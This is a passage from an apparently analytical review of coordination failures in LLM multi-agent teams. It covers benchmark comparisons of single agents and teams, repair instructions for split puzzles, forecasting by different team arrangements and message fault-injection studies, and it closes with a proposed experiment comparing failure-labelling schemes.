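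For 100 tasks, coordinating everything would cost 230 and coordinating selectively about 134, a saving of 42%. With *c* = 4.4, the saving would be 57%. Ju also had a language model classify 13,417 tasks from a US database of occupations. It classified 58% as needing coordination, which lowers the estimated saving to between 24% and 32%.

Ju presents these figures as upper bounds, because most organisations already coordinate some tasks more than others. The figures also leave out the effects of misclassifying tasks. Wrongly labelling a task as needing coordination wastes tokens, but the opposite mistake can produce an invalid result. Coordination may also be worth the extra tokens when it improves a result that is already correct.

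### Parallel and sequential work

Whether agents need to coordinate is a separate question from whether the task is worth dividing. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team: independent agents whose outputs a program joins, agents under an orchestrator, peers who discuss their work, and teams that combine an orchestrator with peer discussion. The study used nine models, now superseded, and six benchmarks, and gave every arrangement the same tools, instructions and computing budget.

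On questions about company finances, every kind of team did better than one agent. With an orchestrator, the average score rose from 34.9% to 63.1%, a relative gain of 80.8%. On Plancraft, a benchmark in which agents craft items in the game Minecraft, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than one agent.

Traces from the two benchmarks help to explain the contrast. In one, separate agents can study a company's official filings, its operations and the news at the same time. In the other, an agent crafting a stone wall looks up the recipe, moves the materials into place and then crafts the item. The orchestrated team assigned the recipe and inventory checks to separate agents, although the crafting agent could have done both itself. In coordination theory, crafting is a chain of producer–consumer dependencies with nothing to do in parallel, so here the type of dependency does indicate whether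 dividing the work will help.

A competing explanation is that the single agent already scored 56.8% on Plancraft, since Kim and colleagues also found that teams tend to lose their advantage once a single agent scores above about 45%. But a low score isn't enough for a team to help. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, the single agent scored 34.4%, almost the same as on finance, yet independent agents improved on this by only 1.7% and the orchestrated team did 19.2% worse. So task structure probably matters, although the evidence comes mainly from one benchmark at each extreme.

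The paper also predicts the best arrangement from measurements such as the number of tools, the single agent's score and the amount of communication. The prediction was right for 87% of the combinations held back for testing, compared with 20% for a random choice. Those combinations came from the same six benchmarks, so this doesn't show that the method works for a new kind of task. The measurements of coordination also contribute little. The full statistical model explained 37.3% of the variation in scores in cross-validation, while one that used only the language model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents explained 36.0%.

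### The same dependency at different costs

If the type of dependency determined how much performance a team loses, tasks of one type should have similar losses. The 32 split puzzles in *The Collaboration Tax* can test this, because in all of them each agent needs what the other knows. Sun and colleagues sorted the puzzles into three families: spatial ones such as mazes, relational ones about how things are connected, and constraint puzzles such as timetables.

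Teams lost the largest share of the solo score on spatial puzzles and the smallest on constraint puzzles, and this order held for all 11 models. The weakest models lost about half of their solo score overall. The type of dependency doesn't capture what agents have to align or how far an error spreads, and the puzzle families differ in both. In a maze, the agents need the same coordinates and one wrong step ruins the rest of the path, while a mistake about one relation usually affects only one answer.

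Sun and colleagues also tested repairs by adding four instructions to the agents' prompts: state only facts that appear in one of the two views, ask the partner for missing facts, combine both views before deciding, and recompute an answer before accepting it. The table shows what share of the loss these instructions recovered.

| Instructions | Spatial | Relational | Constraint | All puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
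| All four | 27% | 41% | 53% | 38% |
| Without "state only known facts" | 37% | −2% | 46% | 28% |
| Without "ask" | 12% | 18% | 28% | 18% |
| Without "combine" | 30% | 28% | 55% | 36% |
| Without "recompute" | 2% | 3% | 29% | 10% |

The paper concludes that each family has its own bottleneck: recomputing in spatial puzzles, stating only known facts in relational puzzles, and asking questions in constraint puzzles. But the table gives at least as much support to a simpler reading, that the instruction to recompute helps with every kind of puzzle. In the relational and constraint puzzles, removing that instruction did about as much damage as removing the one for the supposed bottleneck. Neither reading is secure, because the uncertainty is large, up to 38 percentage points either way for relational puzzles. If the simpler reading is right, though, a developer doesn't need a fine classification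 to choose the instruction.

### Predicting from the configuration

Another approach is to predict failures from how a team is organised. In *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026) wrote down a prediction for each of five team arrangements before running them. All five used Claude Opus 4.6 with the same tools, and estimated the probability of 100 events that people had bet on. Making the predictions first avoids the circularity of finding an unmanaged dependency only after a run has failed.

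They scored the forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 otherwise. A forecast of 0.8 scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, so lower is better. The score splits into three parts:

Brier score = uncertainty + calibration error − discrimination

Uncertainty depends only on the questions and was 0.249 here. Calibration error is high if, for example, events given a probability of 80% happen only half the time. Discrimination is high if the forecasts separate events that happen from those that don't.

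| Arrangement | Predicted calibration error | Predicted discrimination | Observed error | Observed discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent forecasts, averaged | Moderate | High | 0.020 | 0.110 | 0.159 |
| Debate | Falls over the rounds | Falls over the rounds | 0.020 | 0.100 | 0.170 |
| Orchestrator with specialists | Low | Moderate | 0.025 | 0.112 | 0.162 |
| Pipeline | Depends on the first agent | Depends on the first agent | 0.013 | 0.109 | 0.153 |
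| Discussion until agreement | Very low relative to the agreed value | Very low | 0.026 | 0.094 | 0.181 |

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov count three of the five predictions as correct, which is generous. Almost any result would fit the prediction for the pipeline. The agents that had to agree discriminated worst, as expected, but they also had the highest calibration error. The orchestrator was poorly calibrated, although it was predicted to be well calibrated. None of the ten comparisons between arrangements showed a statistically significant difference after correction for multiple comparisons, and the researchers estimate that confirming even the clearest differences would require 400 to 500 questions.

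If the differences are real, the type of task can't explain them, because the questions were the same throughout. DPBench gives much stronger evidence of this kind. A rule for which fork to take first was enough to stop one model's frequent deadlocks, even though the shared-resource dependency was still there. A developer who knows the type can see that the forks need managing and that a fixed order might help, but whether a run fails depends on the mechanism used to manage them.

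### Injecting faults

Researchers can test repairs more directly by causing a failure on purpose, a method known as fault injection. *When Messages Go Wrong* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the largest such study of messages between agents, ran more than 29,000 trials on 100 tasks such as online shopping, website administration and fixing software. The study dropped, delayed, damaged or shortened a message between two agents and then tracked what happened.

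The faults in Zhou and colleagues' study correspond fairly well to parts of the producer–consumer dependency. A lost message is a transfer failure, and a message that arrives with missing or wrong facts is a usability failure. They tested the kind of repair that the theory recommends for each. The repair for transfer failures resent lost messages and discarded duplicates. The repair for usability failures checked whether a message contained the required evidence and, if it didn't, fetched the evidence again from its source.

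Of 106 runs that failed without protection, the first repair rescued 72 and the second rescued the other 34, with no run rescued by both. This is the best evidence so far that the kind of failure determines which repair will work. But the researchers knew which fault they had injected and designed a repair for each kind, so the result doesn't show that a developer could identify the right repair from a trace.

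The kind of fault also affected whether anyone would notice it. Among failed runs with complete records, 76% of those with shortened messages continued without an immediate sign of trouble. When the last report before the final decision was lost, every failure was immediately visible.

The dependency type was a much poorer guide to how much damage a fault would do. Altered facts and missing facts are both usability failures, but their effects varied by task. Altered facts caused 99.6% of the shopping tasks to fail but only 3.1% of the software tasks. Missing facts caused 53% of the shopping tasks and all of the software tasks to fail. Part of the difference comes from the scoring, which could count a correct answer as a failure if the required evidence hadn't reached the final agent.

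The structure of the team mattered even more. In the website tasks, every run failed when the worker's final report was lost and that report was the only route to the deciding agent. When the worker also had a direct link to that agent, 94% to 100% of runs succeeded. Across a common set of faulty runs, adding such a link fixed 19% to 27% of failures, while changing the language model fixed at most 4.5%. The link made almost no difference if the fault occurred before the worker had produced anything to send.

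To predict the outcome, then, a developer would need to know where in the run the message was lost and whether the same information was available elsewhere. The dependency type includes neither fact, but both should be visible in the list of activities and resources that an analyst uses to determine the type.

So far, fault injection has concentrated on messages and tools. Zhou and colleagues mention MAS-FIRE, a tool that injects a broader range of faults, including communication faults. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) describes another tool, which can disturb messages, model calls and tool calls. The paper lists coordination faults as future work. Similar experiments could give two agents the same assignment, remove a lock or delete one requirement from a plan, and then test whether the repair for that type of dependency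 works better than the repairs for other types.

### The missing test

Developers have to diagnose unplanned failures from traces, without the known causes that injected faults have. Wang and colleagues come closest to assessing repairs for such failures. For the 95 failed runs mentioned earlier, their model annotator also judged which controls could have addressed the error. It judged that returning the agent to an earlier state would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56, the fault lay in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again. In 72% of the runs, the trace contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in most of these no agent acted on it. But nobody reran the systems with the repairs in place to test these judgements.

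A proper test would have annotators label the same traces by dependency type and by MAST, then compare the two schemes on how well annotators agree and how often the labels lead to a successful repair.

1. The researchers collect failed runs from pipelines, orchestrated teams and parallel peers, with the full input to every agent. MAST's own traces would not do by themselves, because they include so few parallel teams.
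2. They randomly assign annotators to one of the two schemes and train both groups for the same length of time. The annotators who use dependency types list the activities and resources before they learn how the run ended.
3. Two annotators from each group label every trace independently.
4. Developers who haven't seen the trace receive one of the labels and a description of the system, and choose from a fixed list of repairs.
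5. The researchers apply the chosen repair and run the system many times with the same computing budget.

Comparing annotator agreement across the two schemes would need some care because kappa depends on the number of categories and how common each one is. Five types of dependency in three states make 15 combinations, close to MAST's 14 modes, and the five types alone could be compared with MAST's three categories. MAST also allows several labels per run, so the researchers would have to ask both groups to mark one main failure or compare the labels one at a time.

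The repairs need controls. Some systems will succeed on a second attempt without any change, so the researchers should also rerun every system unchanged. A third group of developers should receive a short description of the failure but no label. In a fourth condition, the researchers should add the same general repair to every system, such as an instruction to recompute results before accepting them. If this general repair works as well as the repairs developers choose, neither classification is worth the annotators' time.

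If repairs succeeded in 40% of cases when chosen with MAST and 55% when chosen by dependency, the test would need about 170 failures per group to detect the difference with 80% power at the usual 5% significance level. Comparing the two schemes on the same failures could reduce that number.

Comparing the repairs would be more informative than comparing the agreement figures, and the researchers should report the repair results separately for different kinds of failure. Dependency labels seem most likely to help with handoffs and clashing outputs. MAST may do better when an agent doesn't know when to stop or checks its work badly, because the dependency types often have no label for these failures.
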